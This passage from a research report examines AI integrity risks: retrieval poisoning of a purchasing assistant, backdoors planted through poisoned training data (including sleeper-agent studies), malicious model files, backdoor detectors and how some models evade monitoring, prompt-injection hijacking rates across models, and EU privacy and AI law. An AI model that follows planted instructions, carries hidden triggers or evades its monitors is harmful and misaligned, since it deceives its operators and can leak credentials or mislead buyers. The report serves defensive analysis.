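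The Coalition's objection to the truthfulness rule shows how readily people treat false answers as accidents. The Coalition argued that no available model can guarantee accuracy, because hallucination and factual error are inherent in the technology. This is true and a fair objection to an absolute rule, but it does not distinguish errors a contractor can't avoid from errors somebody plants. A contractor might reasonably escape blame for unavoidable errors and still have a duty to guard against planted ones.

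While arguing against the foreign-control rules, the Business Software Alliance acknowledged that contractors often cannot trace a model's origins. Developers routinely adapt one model from another or train a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The Alliance said these practices "systematically obscure a model's original lineage" and that standard documentation often leaves out the connections. If so, a supplier asked where its model came from may give an honest but incomplete answer, and a reviewer looking for a possible backdoor will learn little from it.

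### What the final clause requires

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a class deviation, an agency-wide departure from its existing purchasing rules. The clause's effective date was 19 October 2026 (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*), though officials could use it at once (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). GSA planned to include it in a November update to its main government-wide contracts, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

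| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "commercial efforts" to ensure the system is truthful | must ensure the model is truthful | "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritize accuracy |
| Changes that make outputs less truthful | report within 7 days | report within 7 days | report within 7 days |
| Government's power to suspend use | until the contractor fixes the problem | until the contractor fixes the problem | at any time |
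| Other firms covered | any AI service provider | firms in four defined roles | subcontractors that handle government data |

The last row could weaken protection against a tampered model. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and the final clause largely does this. The principle works well for confidentiality, because a firm that never receives the data can't leak it, but less well for integrity. If a contractor runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the developer never handles government data and would probably fall outside the clause, even though the developer's weights influence every answer. The main contractor remains responsible for complying with the clause, but it may have no way to inspect how the developer trained the model.

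GSA doesn't require contractors to pass the foreign-control requirements down for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published. Whatever GSA's reason, the distinction makes sense for integrity, because outsiders can search published training data for signs of poisoning but have much less to examine when they have only the weights.

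The final clause is stronger on testing because it lets the government assess a model for truthfulness and any other factor it chooses. An agency could therefore plant a harmless false document in its own corpus and see whether the system repeats it. The reported terms don't require this test, and the other factors they list, such as bias and unsolicited ideological content, suggest different ones.

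### When the poisoned documents belong to the buyer

Even a perfect questionnaire is limited by who fills it in. Suppose the manufacturer buys its purchasing assistant from a software company, which answers all 18 of Purdue's questions honestly. The company encrypts the data, tests each new model before switching to it, and has an excellent report from its auditor. A parts supplier then uploads the false price list, and the assistant quotes €14.20 even though every answer on the form is still true.

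The software company could not have given the missing information, because it was the manufacturer that decided to let every registered parts supplier upload files and to have the assistant search those files together with signed contracts. Purdue's RAG example has the same problem. Its strong answer refers to "our internal departmental policy PDFs", which sounds like a university department describing its own files. An outside AI supplier would not know who in the department can edit them.

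Contracts can divide this responsibility more clearly than questionnaires do. GSA's June draft distinguished the government's data from "Background Data", meaning the contractor's own reference materials and knowledge bases, and the final clause keeps the distinction. GSA introduced it to settle ownership, but it also indicates who can check each collection. A contractor can verify its own product manuals. It can protect an agency's documents from intruders, but it has no independent way to know whether a policy or price in them was correct when the agency supplied it. Web pages belong to neither side, so neither can control what they contain.

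The supplier still controls part of the risk. The Coalition accepts that a contractor can document how it sets up prompts, validates its retrieval system and samples outputs. The final clause requires contractors to provide guidance and technical capability where compliance depends on how the buyer sets up the model. The manufacturer can therefore ask the software company whether its product shows the source of each answer, or can rank signed contracts above uploaded files. But the manufacturer has to switch those features on and decide which sources deserve more trust. Its purchasing department, which never receives the form sent to the software company, also has to establish who may upload a price list and whether anyone compares it with the contract.

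## Does running an open-weight model in-house remove the risk?

Running an open-weight model in-house removes a large confidentiality risk, because prompts and documents no longer go to an AI supplier. It also lets a company decide when its model changes. But it does little against corrupted information. A false price list can lead to wrong answers as easily with a model on the company's own servers as with one in a supplier's data centre. The model also still comes from outside, so it may contain a backdoor. Current tests can find some backdoors but can't show that a model has none.

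### What in-house deployment achieves

Maor (2026), in *The Governance Gap in Open-Weight AI and What to Do About It*, names lower costs, data privacy and greater control as the reasons organizations adopt open-weight models. The privacy argument is strong because a company that runs the model itself doesn't have to send its prompts to a supplier. With a hosted model, the supplier receives every prompt, including any contract passages the retriever has added. The supplier may promise not to keep the prompts or train on them, but the customer has to trust it to honour that promise and keep intruders out.

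Some buyers also want sovereignty, meaning that no foreign company or government can reach their data or cut off their service. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can make a US provider hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Europe. If a European manufacturer moves its assistant from a US provider to its own hardware, no US provider holds the data any more, so a foreign authority would have to approach the manufacturer itself. Running the model on servers rented from a US cloud company, which people often also call self-hosting, would not have this effect.

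Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing models and datasets, gives an example in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). After an intruder broke into its systems in July, its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried commercial hosted models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own servers. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it sent none of the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

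In-house deployment also helps with integrity. A supplier can change a hosted model or retire the version a customer has tested, but weights on a company's own disk stay the same until somebody replaces them. Keeping one version, known as pinning, makes tests repeatable. If the purchasing assistant starts to give a different price for the same part, the company can rule out a change of model and look at the documents. It can also keep complete logs of prompts and retrieved passages without showing them to an outsider, which avoids much of the conflict between tracing and secrecy in GSA's draft clause. And it can examine the weights, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

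### What still comes in from outside

The purchasing assistant has run in-house from the start, but a parts supplier could still make it quote €14.20 instead of €12.40. Owning the servers doesn't prevent this, because the false price arrives in a document the company chose to accept.

| What comes in | Who can influence it | What could go wrong | What in-house deployment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
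| Retrieved documents | parts suppliers, website owners, staff | a false price or a hidden instruction | the company can log everything the model reads |
| Model files | the developer, or whoever uploaded the copy | a program that runs when someone loads the model | the program now runs on the company's own machines |
| Weights | the developer, and anyone who can alter its training data | a backdoor | the company can examine the weights |
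| Updates | the same people | a new backdoor or a new weakness | the company decides when to update |

Confidentiality isn't complete either, since the supplier's brochure described earlier could make even this in-house assistant leak a rival's price.

Pinning a model version protects the company from a bad update, but it also preserves any weakness the model already has. An attacker can download the same weights, practise in private until an attack works, and expect it to keep working until the company changes models. Attackers who practise on a hosted model have less privacy, because suppliers often monitor prompts for malicious intent, as Migdal (2025) points out in *The security paradox of local LLMs*.

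### Model files that run programs

Weights are only numbers, but the files that hold them can contain programs. Hive Security describes two ways this happens. Some models are saved in pickle, a Python data format that can include commands that run when the file opens. Loading software may also have a setting that makes it run any program supplied with the model. The newer safetensors format stores the numbers without any commands, but it doesn't protect someone who runs a script from the same download.

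On 7 May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer found such a script in a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face. According to its report, *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and added a program that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. The fake was among the site's top trending entries and showed more than 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it. The first version of the report called that count "likely artificially inflated", so it is a poor guide to the number of victims. Since attackers can apparently inflate download counts, a high count is also poor evidence that a model is safe.

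The July intrusion at Hugging Face also began with an uploaded file. A malicious dataset exploited two flaws in the software that processed datasets, which let the attacker run programs on the company's servers and steal credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence that the attacker had altered any public model or dataset. But an attacker who replaced a popular model's files on such a site could reach every company that later downloaded them.

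### What a checksum can prove

The usual protection against replaced files is a checksum, a short code that software calculates from a file's entire contents. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing even one weight gives a different code, and nobody has a practical way to make another file with the same code. A company can calculate the checksum of its download and compare it with the one the developer published. If they match, the download is, for all practical purposes, identical to the developer's file.

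The company needs to get the published checksum from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a model on a website may also be able to replace the checksum beside it. A digital signature helps because only someone with the developer's secret key can produce it.

Neither a checksum nor a signature shows that the model is free of backdoors. If the backdoor was already in the weights when the developer calculated the checksum, the codes will match perfectly. Let *W* stand for the weights and *f_W(x)* for the model's answer to a prompt *x*. A checksum tests whether

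*W*(downloaded) = *W*(published)

To rule out a backdoor, the company would have to know that the model's output *f_W(x)* is acceptable for every possible input *x*, and it cannot try them all. If the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token triggers. Testing each one once, at 1,000 prompts a second, would take about 32,000 years. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the trigger by chance, and even if one did, the tester would still have to recognize a subtly wrong answer.

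Many companies also run compressed copies of a model, which store each weight with fewer bits and need less hardware. A compressed copy has a different checksum from the original, so a company that downloads one from a stranger can use the checksum only to confirm that it received what the stranger uploaded. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used an 8-bit version of the model and checked it for errors by reproducing the developer's published scores on two benchmarks. This is a good way to find accidental damage, but a backdoored copy would pass because it behaves normally unless the input contains its trigger.

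### A backdoor from 250 documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor without access to the developer's computers, because developers train their models on text from the public web, which anyone can add to. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of that text, and that this would become impractical as datasets grew.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their percentage of the training data. They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, running each set-up three times. Of these, 36 trained on about 20 tokens (words or word fragments) per parameter. The other 36, all in the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that amount. Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents.

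Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed string of characters that served as the trigger, and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The researchers wanted the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. They measured the perplexity of its output and counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents | Did 250 documents work? |
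|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | yes |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | about 0.001% | yes |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | about 0.0003% | yes |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | yes |

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't protect it. This is probably because larger models learn more from each example, which makes up for the dilution.

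Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. They trained Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They got the same result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune, so this kind of poisoning isn't specific to open-weight models.

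These experiments are still far from a backdoor in a product. Gibberish is easy to notice and of little use to a parts supplier, and a more complicated behaviour might take more documents. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, while the biggest open-weight models have a trillion or more. Developers also filter their data and continue training afterwards. In a separate test on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trigger switched the output from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors from their main experiment would survive the training that turns a model into an assistant, and they write that their work doesn't demonstrate a complete attack.

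The developers of Gaperon-8B, a model that anyone can download, planted a harmless backdoor during its original training. A nine-token Latin phrase switches the model's output from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the first 10% to 20% of the model's layers assemble the trigger, and that the signal then travels separately from the model's normal processing of languages. A defence that looks for signs of French in the middle layers would therefore miss the backdoor.

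Open weights also give attackers a more direct route, because anyone can download a genuine model, add a backdoor and publish the result under a similar name. slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU* reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery added a backdoor to a downloaded 7-billion-parameter model for less than $50. In a coding agent, the model worked normally until a particular phrase appeared, then stole credentials. This is a second-hand account of a demonstration, but the low cost is plausible for a model of that size. Unofficial copies are therefore a greater worry than the developer's original, which an attacker could backdoor only by getting documents past the developer's filters or with inside help.

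### Sleeper agents and safety training

Ordinary safety training can fail to remove a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training. Training the models on examples designed to provoke the bad behaviour sometimes taught them to recognize the trigger more precisely, which hid the behaviour better. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

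The researchers planted these backdoors with full control of the training, so the study did not show that an outsider could plant one or that any released model had one. Souly and colleagues showed that a few documents can implant a backdoor during a model's original training, but neither study showed that a backdoor implanted this way would last.

### What backdoor detectors could find in 2026

A company can scan a model only if it has the weights, so this is where in-house deployment could help most against backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presented a scanner for open-weight models in February. According to AI News (2026), it needs to know neither the trigger nor the behaviour that the attacker wanted. It relies on the tendency of a backdoored model to reveal text it has memorized and to process triggers in unusual ways. *Microsoft Develops Scanner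 to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* describes three steps:

1. The scanner gets the model to reproduce text it memorized in training, which may include poisoned examples.
2. It picks out fragments of that text that could be triggers.
3. It scores each fragment for three signs of a backdoor and returns a ranked list of suspects.

Microsoft's team describes the scanner's false positive rate as low (The Hacker News, 2026). But the scanner works best when a trigger always produces the same output, and Microsoft warns that it doesn't detect every backdoor. A model that slightly favoured one supplier, in answers worded differently each time, would be harder to detect.

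*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that finds triggers without running the model. It calculates a statistic from the weights and identifies the most suspicious token in the vocabulary. To test it fairly, Khilar fixed the rule before creating new backdoors, and the method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases. Both models were small, with fewer than 400 million parameters. The method also failed when an attacker trained the model to avoid it. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first somewhere in the weights, but another token had the highest score overall.

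Another approach is to monitor the model in use and flag inputs it handles abnormally, which doesn't require guessing the trigger in advance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a simple trigger and reports an AUROC of 0.987 to 0.992. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

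Even a detector with such a high score may leave staff with many false alarms. It might catch 80% of triggered answers while wrongly flagging 1% of normal ones. If the purchasing assistant gives 5,000 answers a month and a supplier uses a trigger once, the detector would raise about 50 false alarms and have an 80% chance of catching the triggered answer. Staff could check that many, but they would have to compare each flagged answer with the signed contracts.

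The attacker's goal also affects the chance of detection. *BackFlush* (2026) criticizes earlier detectors for mostly looking for narrow, explicit patterns, such as hate speech, and not carrying over to misinformation. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) tries to find a mechanism common to many backdoors, which would allow one detector for all of them. It also cites research in which models altered their internal activity to evade monitoring. A clean scan in 2026 therefore justifies somewhat more confidence in a model, especially that it has no crude backdoors, but it doesn't replace checking where the model came from.

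### Do open-weight models follow planted instructions more often?

A model without a backdoor can still be easy to manipulate through the documents it reads. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models, which NIST summarized in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI built agents on each model and hid malicious instructions in their tasks. Agents based on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely as US frontier models to follow them. In the simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' passwords.

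The ratio alone doesn't show how often this happened, since an increase from 0.5% to 6% and one from 5% to 60% are both twelvefold. CAISI also has a political role. The US government has directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and the Commerce Secretary used the results to call reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". This is a reason to look for other measurements, though it doesn't make CAISI's wrong.

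According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself instead of using DeepSeek's own service, so its results apply to companies that host the models themselves. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. Running the weights in-house keeps a company's data out of China, but it doesn't remove any slant the model acquired in training.

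In the Gray Swan competition described earlier, Dziemian and colleagues found that open-weight models were generally more vulnerable than closed ones, but the two groups overlapped considerably. Attempts against Kimi K2, an open-weight model, succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the researchers reran the successful attacks on every model, 51% worked on Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier, almost the same as on the most vulnerable open-weight model. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Kimi K2 when it reasoned before answering and 35% when it didn't, and a company that runs its own model has to choose that setting itself.

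Newer open-weight models can resist hijacking much better. In July 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2, which it considered probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released in June. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, hidden in emails, calendar entries and documents, and used the best ones for each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI then used software to develop new attacks for each model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed US ones. This harder test covered only one malicious task, so the ranking is tentative. CAISI and its British counterpart also tested Kimi K3 that month, but their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) focused on its hacking ability, not on how easily others could hijack it.

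GLM-5.2 did poorly on a different test, run by the security company F5, which scores models on how well they resist common prompt injections and jailbreaks. In July 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 46.58, far below Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B at 81.13 and the leader, Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 5, at 93.08. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because F5's score includes how easily someone can get harmful or forbidden content out of a model, while CAISI measured whether an agent obeyed instructions hidden in its data. CAISI's test is more relevant to the purchasing assistant because the assistant's users are the company's own buyers.

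### Two studies that companies often need to read with care

The same distinction applies to *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), a widely quoted Cisco study. It tested eight open-weight models, attacking each with 1,024 single prompts and with repeated attempts over longer conversations. On average, single prompts succeeded 13% of the time and conversations 64%. The highest success rate for conversations was 93%, against Mistral Large-2.

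These attacks were mostly jailbreaks, which come from the person talking to the model. A supplier who uploads one document can't hold a conversation with the purchasing assistant, so the 64% figure isn't an estimate of that risk. Cisco used its own commercial testing product and recommends the kind of security products it sells. Another language model judged the results. The study tested no closed models, so it can't show that open-weight models are worse than closed ones.

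Migdal, writing for the software company Quesma, claims that local models are "much more prone to being tricked" than frontier models. The evidence comes from one open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The attack prompt asked for an ordinary web program with a hidden feature that would let an outsider run commands on the server, and passed the feature off as a joke. The model complied in 95% of 100 runs with the most effective prompt and in 86% of 800 runs with other versions. Another attack, which first distracted the model with a series of quick questions, succeeded 43.5% of the time.

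Migdal did this work for a contest to find flaws in that model, so looking for the most effective prompts made sense. The only comparison with frontier models is a few spot checks on GPT-5, where the hidden-feature attack failed but the distraction attack sometimes worked. The study is good evidence that gpt-oss-20b will write dangerous code if a developer pastes in malicious text, but weak evidence about local models in general.

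### "Open-weight", "in-house" and "small" are different things

Much of the confusion comes from treating these three words as if they meant the same. A company can rent access to an open-weight model from a cloud provider, and some developers install closed models on customers' own servers. An open-weight model can have 1 billion parameters or a trillion. Each property affects integrity differently:

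| Property | Effects on integrity |
|---|---|
| Open-weight | the company can examine the weights, but attackers can practise on an identical copy and publish altered versions |
| In-house | the company controls logs and updates, but loses the supplier's filters and monitoring |
| Small | the model may be worse at recognizing manipulation |

None of the comparisons above isolates one of these properties. CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation compared models from different developers, with different training and abilities. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, the closed models also had their suppliers' extra safeguards switched on, while the open-weight models had none. This was realistic, because downloaded models don't come with such safeguards, but some of the closed models' advantage may have come from filters that a company could add itself. Migdal compared a small open-weight model with a much larger closed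 one, so any difference could be due to size, training or the supplier's safeguards.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger models resist attacks better. In the Gray Swan competition, Anthropic's more capable Claude models were more robust, with 1.3% of attempts succeeding against Haiku 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. Across all the models, however, Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between capability and resistance, which could have been due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same conclusion from these data. In Cisco's test, attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded least often against the smallest model, Google's Gemma-3-1B, at 26%. That could reflect Google's safety training, as Chang and colleagues suggest, or the model may have been too weak to follow a long manipulation.

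CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that many manufacturers don't own. A company that insists on in-house deployment but has only a few ordinary machines will probably choose a much smaller model, or a compressed copy from someone it doesn't know. It should test whichever model it chooses with its own settings and documents, because CAISI's results may not apply.

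## What do privacy and AI laws require about integrity?

Privacy and AI laws cover integrity more fully than many people assume, but the binding rules apply only to certain kinds of data, systems or companies. The EU's privacy law treats both altered and leaked records as breaches, but only if the records are about a person. The EU's AI Act names data poisoning only for high-risk systems, and that rule will not apply before December 2027. The documents that deal most directly with corrupted AI data are voluntary guidance.

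### How the GDPR treats altered records

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), usually called the GDPR, is the EU's main privacy law. It governs personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Most of its duties fall on the controller, the organization that decides why and how to process the data. Five provisions bear on integrity:

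| Provision | Content | What it adds on integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | personal data must be accurate, and the controller must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase errors | covers false data, whatever made it false |
| Article 5(1)(f), "integrity and confidentiality" | security against unauthorized processing and accidental loss, destruction or damage | covers unauthorized changes |
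| Article 4(12), definition of a breach | a security failure that leads to destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure or access | an alteration is a breach even if nothing leaks |
| Article 32, security | measures that suit the risk, including the ongoing integrity of systems | covers systems as well as records |
| Article 33, notification | the controller must tell the regulator about a breach within 72 hours, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | applies to altered data as well as leaked data |

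Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's GDPR has integrity in its name but doesn't mention alteration. It covers alteration through the law's definition of "processing", which includes "adaptation or alteration", so changing a record without permission counts as unauthorized processing. Article 32 explicitly requires controllers to consider the risk of alteration when they decide how much security they need.

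The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, divides personal data breaches into those of confidentiality, integrity and availability in its *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023). It counts any unauthorized or accidental alteration of personal data as an integrity breach. One incident can involve all three types.

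France's privacy regulator, CNIL, gives the example of someone who breaks into a school's database and changes pupils' results. The school may have to notify the regulator even if the intruder copied nothing. Verizon's narrower definition of a breach would exclude this case.

The accuracy principle goes further because it applies even without a security failure. If a clerk mistypes a date of birth or a chatbot invents a criminal conviction, the data is inaccurate even though nobody broke in. But the duty is less strict, since the controller has to take only reasonable steps, and what counts as reasonable depends on what the data is for.

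### Where the GDPR stops

All of these duties apply only to personal data. The EDPB notes that a personal data breach is just one kind of security incident. For the manufacturer with the purchasing assistant, the duties leave out much of what an attacker might want to change.

| Event | Personal data? | What the GDPR requires |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier uploads a price list with €14.20 for a part that costs €12.40 | no | nothing |
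| Someone alters the safety manual for a machine | no | nothing |
| The company's negotiated prices leak to a rival | no | nothing |
| An intruder changes a self-employed consultant's bank details | yes | notify the regulator of an integrity breach, unless a risk to the consultant is unlikely |
| A supplier uploads a false report that a rival's named sales manager committed fraud | yes | correct or erase it |
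| The buyers' questions leak with their names attached | yes | notify the regulator of a confidentiality breach, unless a risk to the buyers is unlikely |

The GDPR covers neither the leaked prices nor the false ones, so the limit comes from the kind of data rather than a preference for confidentiality. A company that uses the GDPR as its main guide to AI risk could overlook both problems.

The false report about the sales manager clearly falls under the accuracy principle, but it may not count as a breach, because the supplier had permission to upload documents and changed no existing record. Much retrieval poisoning also uses permitted uploads and leaves existing records unchanged.

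The GDPR does protect the price list indirectly. The assistant stores buyers' names and questions, so the manufacturer has to secure the system, and the same access controls and tests will keep some intruders away from the prices. But Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk to people's rights and freedoms, and a price that is €1.80 too high hardly affects those.

The EU is revising the GDPR, but the reported changes would leave this limit in place. Member states agreed a negotiating position in October, which the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) describes as simplifying the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber reporting. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that the position would keep the current definition of personal data and give each country one entry point for reporting cyber and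 data incidents, instead of the single EU entry point first proposed. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing rules still apply.

### What organizations report to the French regulator

Organizations seldom report a breach of integrity alone. CNIL received 6,167 breach notifications in 2025, and 94% involved a loss of confidentiality (CNIL, *Cybersécurité*, 2026). The share was 87% in 2023 (CNIL, 2024) and 93% in 2024 (CNIL, 2025). CNIL adds that controllers still know little about breaches of integrity and availability.

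More than 6% of the incidents may have involved altered or inaccessible data. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, caused 539 of the notifications, or 9%. CNIL notes that ransomware attacks very often alter personal data or make it unavailable. Only about 370 notifications involved no loss of confidentiality, so more than 100 of the ransomware cases must have involved such a loss.

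The same overlap may explain why notifications without any loss of confidentiality fell from roughly 600 in 2023 to 370 in 2025, even though CNIL reports a clear rise in notifications of lost integrity and availability. Organizations may increasingly be reporting incidents that involve several kinds of loss. The published figures don't separate integrity from availability, so they don't show how often anyone reported a deliberate change to a record.

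CNIL's list of the most common security failings also emphasizes confidentiality. It includes websites that display another person's documents when a visitor changes a number in the address, weak password rules, unencrypted connections and computers that don't lock automatically. Several of these weaknesses would also let an intruder change records, but where CNIL explains the danger, it describes someone gaining access to data.

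### Italy's order against ChatGPT

Italy's 2023 action against ChatGPT looked like a response to a leak. The Associated Press (2023) reported that Italy was blocking the software "in the wake of a data breach". The breach was the bug described earlier, which showed some users other people's conversation histories. Security Affairs' *Italy’s Data Protection Authority temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* quotes the Italian regulator as saying that the breach also affected subscribers' payment information.

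The regulator, known as the Garante, opened an urgent investigation after the breach and wide media coverage of ChatGPT, as Liguori and Foco (2023) explain. On 30 March it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data for the time being. Simmons & Simmons' *The Italian supervisory authority temporarily suspended ChatGPT* lists its concerns:

- OpenAI did not inform the people whose data it collected.
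- It appeared to have no legal basis for using large amounts of personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT's answers were not always factual, so it might process inaccurate personal data.
- OpenAI did not check users' ages, so children might receive unsuitable answers.

None of the four is about the leak. DataGuidance's *Italy* reports that the order cited Articles 5, 6, 8, 13 and 25 of the GDPR. That list omits Article 32, which covers security, but it doesn't exclude security altogether because Article 5 contains the general security principle.

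The third concern is about integrity in the broad sense. The Garante had tested ChatGPT and found that some answers were factually wrong. It repeated this concern in its final decision, *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). A privacy regulator therefore acted on wrong answers about four months after ChatGPT's release, while the news reports emphasized the leak. But it treated the wrong answers as a product defect, and nothing in its stated grounds suggests that it was worried about someone planting them. The management surveys and supplier questionnaires show the same pattern.

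### The bans on DeepSeek

Objections to the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025 were mostly about where data went. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it got the data, what its legal basis was for using it, and whether it was stored in China. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January 2025 the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data.

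Governments that kept DeepSeek off official devices gave similar reasons. Taiwan's digital ministry cited cross-border data transfers and the risk of leaks, and the governor of Texas warned about Chinese apps that harvest data. Australia called DeepSeek an unacceptable security risk, a phrase that could cover tampering but doesn't mention it.

These were sensible objections to a service that sends prompts to China, but they don't apply to a company that runs DeepSeek's weights on its own servers. A ban justified only by data transfers therefore gives no reason to avoid the downloaded model. Yet CAISI's tests later that year found those models easier to hijack with planted instructions than US ones.

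In June 2025, Italy's competition regulator, which also protects consumers, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its models might invent information. The investigation again concerned accidental errors rather than deliberate attacks.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, directly addresses deliberate corruption. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, these include AI for employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI in some regulated products such as medical devices.

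Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. They must resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". The European Commission's *Article 15* reproduces the list of threats that providers must address "where appropriate". The examples below use a hypothetical assistant that ranks job applicants, which would be high-risk.

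| Threat named in Article 15 | Example in a hiring assistant | Main property at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning: manipulating the training data set | false records teach the model to prefer graduates of one college | integrity |
| Model poisoning: manipulating pre-trained components used in training | the downloaded model already contains a backdoor | integrity |
| Adversarial examples or model evasion: inputs designed to make the model err | an applicant hides an instruction in a CV | integrity |
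| Confidentiality attacks | an outsider extracts applicants' details from the model | confidentiality |
| Model flaws | the model has an exploitable weakness | either |

Three of the five threats mainly concern integrity, so a company that began its risk assessment with this list would consider more than leaks. The article also covers accidents, requiring systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Each system's instructions must also state its accuracy.

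The list does not mention retrieval poisoning. A false document in a corpus changes neither the training data nor a component used in training, so it doesn't meet the article's definition of data poisoning or model poisoning. It could count as an input designed to make the model err, because the retriever places the document in the prompt, but a model that accurately repeats a false document has arguably made no mistake. The general duty to resist outsiders who alter a system's outputs may fit better, though a provider could argue that someone with permission to upload documents is not an "unauthorised" third party. The opposite reading seems stronger, since permission to upload documents doesn't extend to manipulating outputs, but the wording allows either.

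Nolte and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify shortcomings in the Act's article on robustness and cybersecurity and compare its legal terms with those of machine-learning research. They explain that researchers study unwanted changes in a model's output whether or not an attacker caused them, and whether the cause lies in the model, its training data or its inputs. A technical standard that used this broader idea would cover poisoned documents.

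The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop a system and sell it or put it into service under their own name. According to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, providers should take suitable security measures. The manufacturer built its own purchasing assistant, so it might count as a provider. But buying parts is not on the list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 would not apply.

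### Why Article 15 does not apply yet

Article 15 was due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect a week before that date, postponed it. The requirements now apply to those uses from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards and national authorities that providers need were late.

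The delay is longer for some systems because those already on the market are exempt. If a provider sells the first copy of a hiring assistant in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

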